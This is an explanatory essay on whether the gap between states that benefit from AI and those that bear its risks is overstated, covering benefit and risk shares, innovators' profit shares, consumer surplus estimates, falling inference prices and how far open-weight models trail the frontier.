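# Is the gap between who benefits from AI and who bears its risks overstated?

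## What the mismatch claim says and how to measure it

Companies in two countries, the United States and China, build most of the world's frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as American-owned and DeepSeek and Alibaba as Chinese-owned. People in nearly every country use such models or feel their effects, and the possible harms cross borders too. They range from lost jobs, through catastrophes (disasters on a very large scale that leave survivors), to human extinction. A common complaint about this arrangement holds that a few states take most of the benefits while the rest of the world bears much of the risk. Call it the mismatch claim. It has three premises:

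1. AI-developing states, meaning those whose firms or agencies build frontier models, capture most of the benefit of advanced AI.
2. Other states bear a large part of the risk.
3. This combination is unjust.

The first two premises are factual claims and the third is a moral judgment. A person can hold any one without the others, and the writers whose views are closest to the mismatch claim mostly assert one or two of the three.

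### Who asserts which premise

The best-known statement about benefits is *The Next Great Divergence*, a report published in December 2025 by the Asia-Pacific office of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). The title refers to the nineteenth century. Most countries were poor in 1800 and incomes barely differed between regions, but by 1900 the industrial powers had pulled far ahead. Many poorer countries have made up some of the lost ground over the past fifty years, and UNDP's press release for the report, *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), warns that AI could erode those gains.

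UNDP attributes the mismatch to two gaps. Countries with good networks, skills and computing power can put AI to work while others miss out, which UNDP calls the "capability gap". Less prepared countries also have fewer defences against disruption from AI, which it calls the "vulnerability gap". *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), a set of slides by UNDP's chief economist for the region, gives examples of both. Rich countries pay to retrain displaced workers, while economies such as Viet Nam and the Philippines face displacement without the budgets to cushion it. Governments with weak regulators come to depend on foreign systems they cannot audit.

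This is close to premises 1 and 2, but not identical. UNDP sorts countries by how ready they are to use AI, so a well-prepared country such as Singapore counts as a winner whether or not it builds frontier models. The harms UNDP describes are lost jobs, exclusion from public services, and strain on power and water, not catastrophes. Its evidence on risk is also thinner than its evidence on capability. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an article restating the thesis, bases the claim that risks "radiate downward" largely on comparisons between groups of workers within countries. In one sample, 4.7% of women's jobs were highly exposed to automation, against 2.4% of men's, and employment has fallen among 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations. For the effect on young workers, Schellekens's slides rely on data from the United States, the leading AI-developing state. UNDP also presents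 the whole divergence as avoidable, warning that it will happen if governments do nothing.

Some writers link the benefits more directly to building AI. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, expect the Global North and China to reap most of the benefits because they produce the advanced models, and the harms to fall disproportionately on vulnerable countries of the Global South. Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, combine premises 1 and 2 when they write that Africa receives "greater AI risks than rewards". They point to technological dependence, harmful extraction of data and exploitative work. Dennis, Manning and Clare (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, are more careful and write only that the benefits "may not be widely shared by default".

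Much of the support for premise 1 comes from figures on inputs. According to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026), the United States had about 75% of the data-centre capacity under construction in September 2025, and Africa and Latin America together have 3% of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures show where AI runs but don't establish who benefits from it, since a data centre in Virginia can serve a clinic in Lagos.

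*Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025), a review essay by a law professor in Singapore, observed that debates about AI usually concern how to reap its benefits and limit its risks, and that people less often ask who will win and who will lose. Distribution drops out for both the optimists, who expect everyone to win, and the gloomiest pessimists, who expect everyone to lose. The observation is slightly dated, since UNDP's report came out later that year, followed by Brookings and by Tombe and Kilungu in 2026. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) still describes the consequences for developing countries as comparatively underexplored, though it cites a 2021 source for this. Most of the newer work compares benefits with economic and social disruption and leaves out catastrophe, so Chesterman's point holds better for the full mismatch claim than for its economic half.

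Premise 3 has at least two separate foundations. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who contributed nothing directly to making them. They give five grounds: human rights, beneficence, the luck of where a person is born, the collective growth of human knowledge, and the injustice of the global economy. They distinguish this claim from any right to govern the technology or to have its risks controlled. Two countries keeping all the gains from AI would therefore violate the claim even if AI were perfectly safe, so it does not depend on Premise 2.

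The mismatch claim can also rest on the risk itself. Economists call a cost that one party's activity imposes on others without compensation an externality, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists catastrophic risk from frontier development as a possible externality of AI. Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn cite such risk externalities as a reason to share AI's gains widely. On this view, the wrong is endangering people without asking or paying them, so the argument depends mostly on premise 2.

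### Benefit capture and risk bearing

Benefit capture is the share of AI's total value that goes to a state's firms, workers, users and treasury. Suppose a translator in Nairobi pays a foreign company $20 a month for an AI model that is worth $50 a month to her. The company receives $20, from which it must cover its costs, and the remaining $30 of value stays in Kenya as consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond the price they pay. A tally of AI companies' revenue would miss that $30. Tax revenue, by contrast, can favor the countries that host AI hardware. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* stresses that the few countries hosting advanced chips can decide how to tax them, while countries that rent the chips from abroad cannot.

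Risk bearing is the share of the expected harm from AI that falls on a state's people, after accounting for their protections. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all the harms. Protections matter because people can be equally in the path of a harm (their exposure) and still lose very different amounts when it occurs (their vulnerability). For example, two countries might each face a 10% chance of an AI-enabled attack on the power grid. The one with backup generators in its hospitals would lose 100 people, while the one without them would lose 1,000. Expected deaths are 10 and 100, so the second country bears about 91% of their combined risk, despite equal exposure.

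Both quantities describe states, which are not the same as the people in them. Tombe and Kilungu describe how, during Kenya's 2024 protests over a tax bill, networks of accounts spread pro-government messages with AI-generated images, some of them implying that foreigners were behind the protests. The government may have benefited from AI there, but the protesters were its targets. Chesterman suspects that the most important divide may be between public and private power, rather than between East and West or North and South. He describes a different mismatch, between leverage and interest. Users have an interest in restraining AI companies but no leverage over them, while the companies have the leverage but no interest in using it if that would reduce their profits. This mismatch could exist even if every state's benefits and risks matched perfectly.

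### A two-group example

In an invented example, one AI-developing state, A, has 20% of the world's population, captures 60% of the benefits of AI, and bears 20% of the expected harm. The other 80% of humanity gets 40% of the benefits and bears 80% of the expected harm.

Dividing each group's benefit share by its risk share gives 60/20, or 3, for A and 40/80, or 0.5, for everyone else. The mismatch claim is, in effect, that the real world looks something like this.

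In the example, the risk per person is the same in A as elsewhere, since A has a fifth of the people and a fifth of the harm, and the rest of the world has four fifths of each. The gap comes entirely from the benefits, because a person in A gets six times as much as a person elsewhere. So premise 2 in its plain form, that other states bear a large part of the risk, can be true even though their people face no greater danger than A's.

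Now change the shares.

| Case | A's benefit share | A's risk share | Ratio for A | Ratio for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| A's benefit share falls | 40% | 20% | 2 | 0.75 |
| A's risk share rises | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Both happen | 40% | 40% | 1 | 1 |

Either change alone narrows the gap considerably but leaves A ahead, and the two together remove it. Each group then has benefits and risks in the same proportion, although the amounts per person still differ, with someone in A getting twice the world average of both and someone elsewhere getting three quarters of it. The last row therefore still shows a lot of global inequality, but no mismatch between who benefits and who bears the risks.

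The example also leaves out differences within A, where the state's overall ratio of 3 could describe almost nobody. Suppose the owners of A's AI companies, 1% of the world's people, take 40 of A's 60 percentage points of benefit and bear 1 of its 20 points of harm. Their ratio is 40. The rest of A's people are left with 20 points of benefit and 19 of harm, a ratio of about 1.05, which is much closer to the foreigners' 0.5 than to the owners' 40.

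### Relative gaps and net gains

Working out whether each group gains on balance requires the total benefits and harms as well as the shares. Suppose AI brings the world 1,000 units of benefit and 100 units of expected harm, measured on the same scale. At the starting shares, A gains 600 and loses 20, for a net gain of 580. Everyone else gains 400 and loses 80, for a net gain of 320. The gap in ratios is unchanged, but both groups are better off with AI than without it.

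If the expected harm rises to 600, everyone else is worse off overall, gaining 400 and losing 480, while A is still 480 ahead. At a harm of 2,000, twice the total benefit, the world as a whole has a net loss of 1,000, but A is still 200 ahead.

Let *B* be the total benefit and *H* the total expected harm. A group with benefit share *b* and risk share *h* gains on balance when *bB* is greater than *hH*, or equivalently when *b*/*h* is greater than *H*/*B*. The ratios in the table are therefore break-even points. A gains until expected harm reaches three times the total benefit, while everyone else gains only until it reaches half the total benefit. Between these two points, A has a reason to press ahead with a technology that leaves the others worse off. When both ratios equal 1, that conflict disappears because the two groups gain or lose together.

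All of this relies on the large assumption that one can measure profits, convenience and deaths on a single scale. The more the harms consist of lost lives rather than lost wages, the more the answer depends on how one converts them to that scale.

In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) used an International Monetary Fund model to simulate ten years of AI-driven productivity growth. In their more optimistic scenario, output ends up 5.4% higher in the United States, 3.5% higher in China and 2.7% higher in low-income countries. Every region gains, but the American gain is twice that of the poorest countries in percentage terms, and far more than twice in money because the American economy is so much larger. If poorer countries' access to AI technology is restricted, the American percentage gain is over three times theirs. In the same simulation the European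 Union and Switzerland gain 4.4%, more than China, so a region's gain does not closely track whether it builds frontier models. The model covers productivity but does not explicitly include unemployment, and it leaves out catastrophes and who gains within each country. Its results therefore bear on *b* and *B*, but not on *h* or *H*.

### Where the counterarguments enter

Different arguments that the mismatch claim is overstated apply to different numbers in the example. Cheap access, imitation by foreign developers, and open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) all tend to lower A's 60% share of the benefits. If the benefits to everyone else rise from 400 units to 900, A's share drops to 40% (600 out of 1,500) and the gap narrows, even though A loses nothing.

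The claim that job losses and catastrophes would hit AI-developing states hardest implies that A's share of the harm is higher than 20%. With total harm at 100, A's share could double because better protection abroad cuts everyone else's harm from 80 to 30. It could also double because A's own harm rises from 20 to about 53 while the rest of the world still suffers 80. The ratio is the same in both cases, but in the second nobody outside A is any safer. This kind of argument can show that A shares in the danger it creates for others, but not that the danger to others is small.

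If human extinction would kill everyone alike, each state's share of that risk is roughly its share of the world's population. For A, that is 20%, the figure the example started with. Equal risk therefore refutes the claim that outsiders face more risk than their share of the population would suggest, but it leaves the ratios at 3 and 0.5.

The remaining option is to accept the shares and dispute premise 3. One might argue that a risk is fair if it falls equally on everyone, or that an arrangement wrongs nobody if everyone gains from it. The strength of the second reply depends on what premise 3 is based on. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend a claim to benefit materially, and people who end up 320 units ahead do benefit. They also concede that their argument from human rights loses its force once people's basic needs are met, so a lopsided split could be acceptable on that ground at least. The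 complaint about risk externalities is harder to answer this way, because people who gain on balance can still object that someone else chose to expose them to the risk.

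## How much of AI's value its producers keep

State A's 60% of the benefits in the earlier example covers both the companies that sell AI and the people in A who use it. One argument that the mismatch claim is overstated starts with the companies:

1. Companies that bring in a new technology usually keep only a small part of its value.
2. Their customers get the rest, through lower prices and better products.
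3. AI has customers all over the world.
4. So a state can build most of the world's AI and still capture a modest share of its value.

Economists have good evidence for step 1, at least for older technologies, and some evidence for step 2 in the case of AI. Step 3 is true. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because it also depends on how much of the value that customers get goes to those in the state that builds AI.

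### Nordhaus's estimate

The usual source for step 1 is Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), which estimates how much of the value of new technology American firms kept between 1948 and 2001. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are what innovators earn above the normal return on their investment and risk. A company that spends $1 billion on research and earns only the normal return on it has none.

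Suppose a product costs $100 to make and competition holds its price at $100. An inventor finds a way to make it for $90. If she can keep a fraction α of the $10 saving, she sells at $90 plus α times $10. With α at 7%, the price is $90.70, so she earns 70 cents on each unit and her customers save $9.30. Her share shrinks as rivals imitate her, patents expire and better products arrive. Nordhaus modelled this as exponential decay at a rate λ, so after *t* years the inventor keeps α*e*^(−λ*t*) of the saving. At a λ of 20% a year, her share falls from 7% to about 2.6% after five years and 1% after ten, while customers still have the cheaper product.

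Nordhaus could not observe α directly, so he looked at whether profit margins across the non-farm economy rose when productivity grew faster. If innovators kept a lot of each productivity gain, margins should have risen a lot in those periods, but they rose slightly. Eight versions of the calculation gave values of α between 5.9% and 10.4%, and he settled on about 7%. He could not estimate both α and the decay rate, λ, from the economy-wide figures, so he assumed a value for λ based on data on how long firms keep renewing their patents. A different λ would have changed α considerably. In one version, α is 3.9% if λ is 10%, and 15.7% if λ is 40%.

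The innovator's 7% share shrinks over time while the full saving lasts, so the innovator's share of the whole surplus is smaller than 7%. It can be calculated by comparing the value of the two over all future years. Nordhaus discounted the future at 10% a year and assumed that the economy grows at 3%. The full saving is then worth 1/0.07 times its first-year value, and the innovator's share is worth α/(0.07 + 0.20) times that value, where α is the initial 7%. The ratio is 7% × 0.07/0.27, or about 1.8%. Nordhaus doesn't print his formula, but he reports a similar figure of 2.2%, with a range from 1.3% to 3.3% across his versions. He writes that American capitalism reduces innovators' profits so much that they barely register in economic statistics.

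The 2.2% excludes ordinary profits and the wages of everyone the innovator employs, both of which matter when the question is about states. Nordhaus also compared American productivity with American profits. He acknowledges that this creates errors in opposite directions, because some of the gains from American inventions appeared abroad and foreign inventions raised productivity in the United States. His figure therefore describes how firms and customers divided the gains, but not how much of the value of American inventions left the country.

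### Whether a postwar average fits AI

An average for the whole American economy combines very different industries. Drug companies keep a substantial part of a new medicine's value while the patent lasts. Farm productivity grew rapidly, but neither farmers nor tractor makers ever became especially profitable as a result.

Judging by their recent results, the AI labs look more like farming. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of $10.9 billion. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Competition explains part of this. OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers from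 Anthropic, and prices have been falling across the industry. Nordhaus doubted that 1990s internet companies would keep much of the value they created, because information costs a lot to produce but little to reproduce, and imitators follow quickly. Both reasons also apply to AI.

But a lab's costs are another company's revenue. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $10 billion, well over half of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. The chip designer Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the three months to October 2026, with a gross margin of 74.8%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That profit is more than twice the combined quarterly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Cloud companies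 also keep a share. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculates that Amazon and Google resold 47% of what Anthropic sold in 2025 and kept about 16 cents of each dollar.

Judging producers' share by the labs' losses therefore understates it, and because Nvidia, Amazon and Google are all American, correcting the error raises the United States' share. Chip profits could overstate producers' share, though, because much of the money for chips comes from investors who expect AI to pay off later. If it doesn't, Nvidia's profits will have been a transfer from other companies' shareholders rather than a share of AI's value.

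Market power could raise the producers' share considerably. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and few newcomers could match that. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup such commitments. It might get there by selling far more at low prices, or by charging more after weaker rivals drop out. If the second happened, and AI companies kept 30% of the value at first and lost only 5% of that share each year, the approximation used above would put their overall share at 17.5% instead of 1.8%.

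Investors have become more optimistic about AI profits. Smith (2025), in *Who will actually profit from the AI boom?*, argued that competition would hold profits down, and noted that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic were together worth less than $1 trillion. In November 2026 Anthropic alone ended its first day on the stock market worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Smith's argument about competition may still be right, but valuations no longer support it as well. But markets have misjudged such profits before. Nordhaus calculated that if internet-era firms could keep 90% of the value they created, their shares should have gained about $5.8 trillion, which is close to their actual gain between 1995 and 2000. If the firms could keep 7%, the gain should have been about $410 billion.

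AI also needs an unusual amount of capital, which makes Nordhaus's definition less informative here. An ordinary 10% return on $1 trillion of data centers is $100 billion a year, and none of it would count as Schumpeterian profit. Leaving it out is reasonable because the same money could have earned a similar return elsewhere, but the owners still receive it as income from AI. All of this makes 2.2% look low for AI, and a round 10% seems a safer working guess.

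### What AI is worth to the people who use it

For step 2, the most direct evidence comes from asking people how much money they would want to go without AI. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American adults who already used generative AI whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a sum drawn at random for each person from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused at each amount traces out a demand curve for the whole group. The first wave, in July 2025, produced 1,491 usable answers, and the second, in March 2026, produced 1,908.

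| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| US adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last row is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by twelve. The same team has since run a third wave, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives a total of $183 billion for July 2026. More people were using AI by then, but the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

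Users value a month of AI at $124.50 on average, but half would give it up for $11.40 or less, so most of the $172 billion comes from a minority who value it highly. About 12% of those offered $500 turned it down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues capped everyone's value at $500, so this group alone contributes about $60 of the average. Multiplying the median by the number of users would give less than $16 billion a year, about an eleventh of the published total.

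The mean is the right figure for calculating a total, because a heavy user's $500 counts as much as anyone else's. But the total then depends on how accurately a fairly small group answered a hypothetical question, and respondents lose nothing by turning down an imaginary $500. People also tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, which may make the estimate too high. On the other hand, the cap on answers understates the value to anyone who would have demanded $2,000. *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, a set of slides by Collis, who co-wrote the study, also reports that in an earlier experiment about Facebook, valuations with real money at stake were 3.5 times the hypothetical ones. The true total could plausibly be half the estimated $172 billion, or double it.

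Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their total with an estimated $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI in 2025, and conclude that consumers capture most of the gains. Collis similarly compared $97 billion of consumer surplus with about $7 billion of revenue for 2024, and concluded that 93% of the gains went to consumers.

Revenue has grown much faster than surplus since then. OpenAI and Anthropic together now take in about $27 billion a quarter, or $108 billion a year, which would reduce consumers' share to 63% if surplus were still $183 billion. That share is too low, because the revenue is worldwide and much of it comes from businesses, whose gains the survey mostly leaves out. Reuters found that subscriptions accounted for only $789 million of Anthropic's $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it, according to PYMNTS's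 *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Revenue also overstates what the two labs gain, because they currently spend more than they earn. Their investors are in effect paying part of their users' bills.

Step 2 therefore looks sound for ordinary users, at least while the labs compete this hard. It is less certain for businesses, which pay for most of the AI they use and which nobody has surveyed in the same way.

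### Free digital goods in thirteen countries

All of these surveys cover only Americans. The closest evidence on how such gains spread across countries concerns older services. In *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries. They offered each person between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month and explained that some of the offers were real. 113 people left and received about $14,400 between them. The researchers also asked many respondents to pick the most and least valuable items from short lists that mixed Facebook with nine other services, including Google Search, WhatsApp and YouTube. They used those choices to work out the other services' value relative to Facebook, and so in dollars.

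The ten services were worth $2.52 trillion a year in total, or about 6% of the countries' combined GDP. People in poorer countries gained more relative to their income. As a share of GDP per person, the value of the services fell by 2.09 percentage points for every extra $10,000 of GDP per person. The researchers conclude that free digital goods reduce inequality in welfare, both within countries and between them. Someone in Mexico can use the same search engine as someone in Norway, and its value is larger relative to her income.

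However, the gap narrows only as a percentage of income. In Collis's slides, the value of the services rises by 0.68% for each 1% rise in GDP per person, so a user in a country twice as rich would get about 60% more value in dollars.

The sample is also a poor guide to the countries at the center of the mismatch claim. Mexico and Romania are the poorest of the 13, most of the others are rich, and none is in Africa or South Asia. Everyone in the sample already used Facebook, so it leaves out people without internet access, who gain nothing directly. If each country counts equally instead of in proportion to its Facebook users, the drop shrinks from 2.09 points to 1.11 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). Five of the eight authors worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, during the research. Unlike search engines, which give everyone the same product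 for free, AI companies charge for heavier use and better models.

One finding in the study counts against the argument that users' gains spread widely. The services cost users almost nothing, and American companies built all of them except TikTok. American users still received $1.29 trillion of the $2.52 trillion in measured value, or 51%. That share would be lower if the sample included the rest of the world.

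### From users to countries

A state can capture much more of AI's value than its producers keep, because users there benefit too. Suppose AI creates 100 units of value and its producers, all in one state, keep 10. Users get the other 90. If users in the producers' state receive 40% of that, they get 36 units, which brings the state's total to 46.

If producers keep a share *k* of AI's value and users in their home state receive a share *u* of the rest, the home state's total share is *k* + (1 − *k*)*u*.

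| Producers keep | Home users get 20% of the rest | Home users get 40% of the rest | Home users get 60% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% (Nordhaus's figure) | 22% | 41% | 61% |
| 10% | 28% | 46% | 64% |
| 30% | 44% | 58% | 72% |

In the middle column, lowering the producers' share from 10% to Nordhaus's 2.2% reduces the home state's share by only five points. With producers at 10%, halving the home users' share from 40% to 20% reduces the home state's share by 18 points. Unless producers keep a great deal, the location of the users matters more than the size of the profits.

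If state A from the earlier example captured 46% of the benefits instead of 60%, its ratio of benefit to risk would fall from 3 to 2.3, and everyone else's would rise from 0.5 to about 0.68. The gap would narrow meaningfully, but a person in A would still get more than three times as much benefit as a person elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that *u* is high for American AI. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Reuters. But sales are only a rough guide to value, and Anthropic is one company with mostly business customers. Some of those customers' gains will also reach other countries. An American firm that uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write its software more cheaply may pass part of the saving on to buyers in Brazil, in which case the 40% in the example should include only the value that stays in the country.

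### Taxes and foreign shareholders

A tax changes a state's share only if the people who bear it live outside the state that collects it. If A taxes the profits of its own AI companies, and all their owners live in A, the money moves from the owners to A's treasury and the total remains 46. If A instead taxes the computing that its companies sell abroad, and the companies add the tax to their prices so that foreign users pay 3 units, A's share rises to 49. Because the countries that host the chips have the advantage in taxing AI hardware, this kind of tax is more likely than one that people in A pay to a foreign treasury.

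Other states could tax what AI companies sell to their citizens. If such a tax took 2 units out of the companies' profits, A would keep 44 units instead of 46. If the companies raised their local prices to cover the tax, users in the foreign state would pay it, and A would still keep 46.

Foreign ownership reduces what A keeps. If foreigners own 30% of the producers, 3 of the 10 units of profit go abroad and A keeps 43. A tax on profits recovers a little of that. At a rate of 20%, A's treasury takes 2 units first, the foreign owners get 30% of the remaining 8, and A keeps 43.6. Even if foreigners owned all of the producers and A didn't tax their profits, A would still have the 36 units that its users receive.

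Foreign investors who buy in late also get less of AI's value than the size of their stake suggests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered its shares to the public in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the UK and parts of Europe, as well as the United States. The company raised $81.3 billion by selling roughly 5% of itself. A pension fund in Tokyo that bought at the offering paid a price that already included the profits investors expected, so it will make a large gain only if Anthropic exceeds those expectations. Most of the gain up to then had gone to earlier shareholders, including thousands of Anthropic's employees and the Silicon Valley investors who had backed it.

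## How cheap inference, open models and imitation spread AI abroad

Users outside state A need good models to gain a larger share of AI's value, and three things help them get those models. The price of inference, or running a trained model to get an answer, is falling very quickly. Developers, most of them Chinese, publish open-weight models that anyone can download. And companies that are behind learn to build what the leaders have already built. All three spread AI that is some months old much better than they spread the newest AI.

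### Why old abilities get cheap while new ones get expensive

In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The example comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarizes a study by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles.

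The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium until rivals catch up. Figures from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fit this pattern. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that a model about as good as GPT-4 cost $20 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) three years ago and costs $0.40 now, a fall of about 3.7-fold a year. At the current price, translating a two-page letter costs roughly a tenth of a cent.

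Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, and estimated where the savings came from. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so they assumed that competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. If so, better technology explains the falling price of open models, and any faster fall across all models comes from companies cutting their margins. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year. Dividing the open-model trend by that fall leaves the contribution of better algorithms. Their estimates imply this breakdown:

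| Benchmark | Total yearly fall in price | Better algorithms | Cheaper hardware | Thinner margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 3.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.5-fold |

The last three columns multiply to give the total, apart from rounding. The estimates are rough, and the 90% confidence interval for the 5.3 runs from 2.4 to 11.5. The breakdown matters because a company can raise its margins again, but a better algorithm will still be known. If margins had not shrunk, the science questions would still have become 4.6 times cheaper in a year, but the mathematics questions would have become only 4.7 times cheaper instead of 11.7.

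Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The bill is the price per token times the number of tokens, and the newest models use far more tokens. Suppose last year's best software agent fixed a bug using 1 million tokens at $10 per million, costing $10. This year a cheaper model fixes the same bug for $1, a tenth as much. This year's best agent can build a whole feature, but it uses 10 million tokens at $10 per million, so its bill is $100, ten times that of last year's best agent.

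Someone who only needs the bug fixed is better off, but Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the trend continues, access to the best models may concentrate among users with large budgets. More encouragingly, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that agents' abilities still doubled about every three months when it counted only models that met a strict cost limit, although its data may overrepresent tasks that AI does cheaply.

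High bills also matter more where wages are low. If the $100 agent does a day's programming, it saves money where a programmer costs $500 a day but not where one costs $60. If the price falls 13-fold within a year, the same work will cost less than $8 and be worth buying in both places. So even when a frontier agent sells for the same price everywhere, poorer countries may get little value from it until it is no longer at the frontier.

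### Open-weight models

Cheap inference is available only while a company is willing to sell it, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever its developer later decides. The rest of the world can therefore use AI at least as good as the best open models.

That floor is a few months behind the frontier. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compares the release date of each major open model with that of the first closed model to score as well. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), a Japanese summary of his results up to December, gives a typical lag of two to six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. In May, Epoch AI (2026) used its own capabilities index to estimate an average lag of four months since January. The gap in ability was about as large as that between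 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Measuring the lag only at release understates how far behind open models are, because the lag grows until the next one comes out. A model that starts two months behind and has no successor for four months will be six months behind when it is replaced. A short lag can also coincide with a large gap in ability if the best closed models have just improved sharply. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that in June the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a common index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

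The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 for reasoning from photos of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer lag may be closer to what users experience on their own tasks.

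Nearly all of the largest and best open models of 2026 are Chinese. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, names Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling as rare American exceptions. Nvidia gives models away to sell chips, Alibaba does so to attract cloud customers, and China's government supports several developers of open models as part of its plan to lead in AI by 2030. Users elsewhere therefore benefit from the rivalry between the United States and China but have little influence over how long it lasts.

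Developers use open models heavily. Eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to hundreds of models, were open, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Open models handled nearly a third of the tokens there by the end of 2025, but closed models took 96% of the revenue between May and September that year. The periods don't match exactly, but open models apparently earned less than a tenth as much per token as closed ones. If users got nearly as much value from each open-model token, very little of that value went to the models' producers.

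These figures show that cheap open models attract developers. They are only indirect evidence about poorer countries, because they do not show where the users live.

Running the best open models is also beyond most people who download them, so the "four months" figure applies to models that somebody else hosts. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup uses at least 64 AI chips. At $30,000 each, 64 chips would cost nearly $2 million before electricity. Tom's Hardware reports that, on the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

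Most users don't need their own hardware, though. A company with the chips can host an open model and sell access, and competition between hosts keeps the price down. In September, the best open model cost about 30% as much as Claude Fable 5 and scored two points lower. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models people could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, and concluded that such models are accessible to billions of people. That seems optimistic for places where few people own a computer with a good graphics card, but people could share one at a school or clinic.

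### How followers catch up

Companies that are behind can learn from the leaders' published research. Finding a method that works can take hundreds of failed experiments, and a paper lets others skip most of them. Even when the leaders publish nothing, rivals can see from a new product that something is possible, which helps them decide what to try.

OpenAI's o1 was the company's first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months after OpenAI announced o1, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). OpenAI had hidden o1's chain of thought, so DeepSeek couldn't simply copy it. R1 was the first model behind a consumer chatbot to show its full chain of thought, and DeepSeek published its parameters, which gave everyone else a working example.

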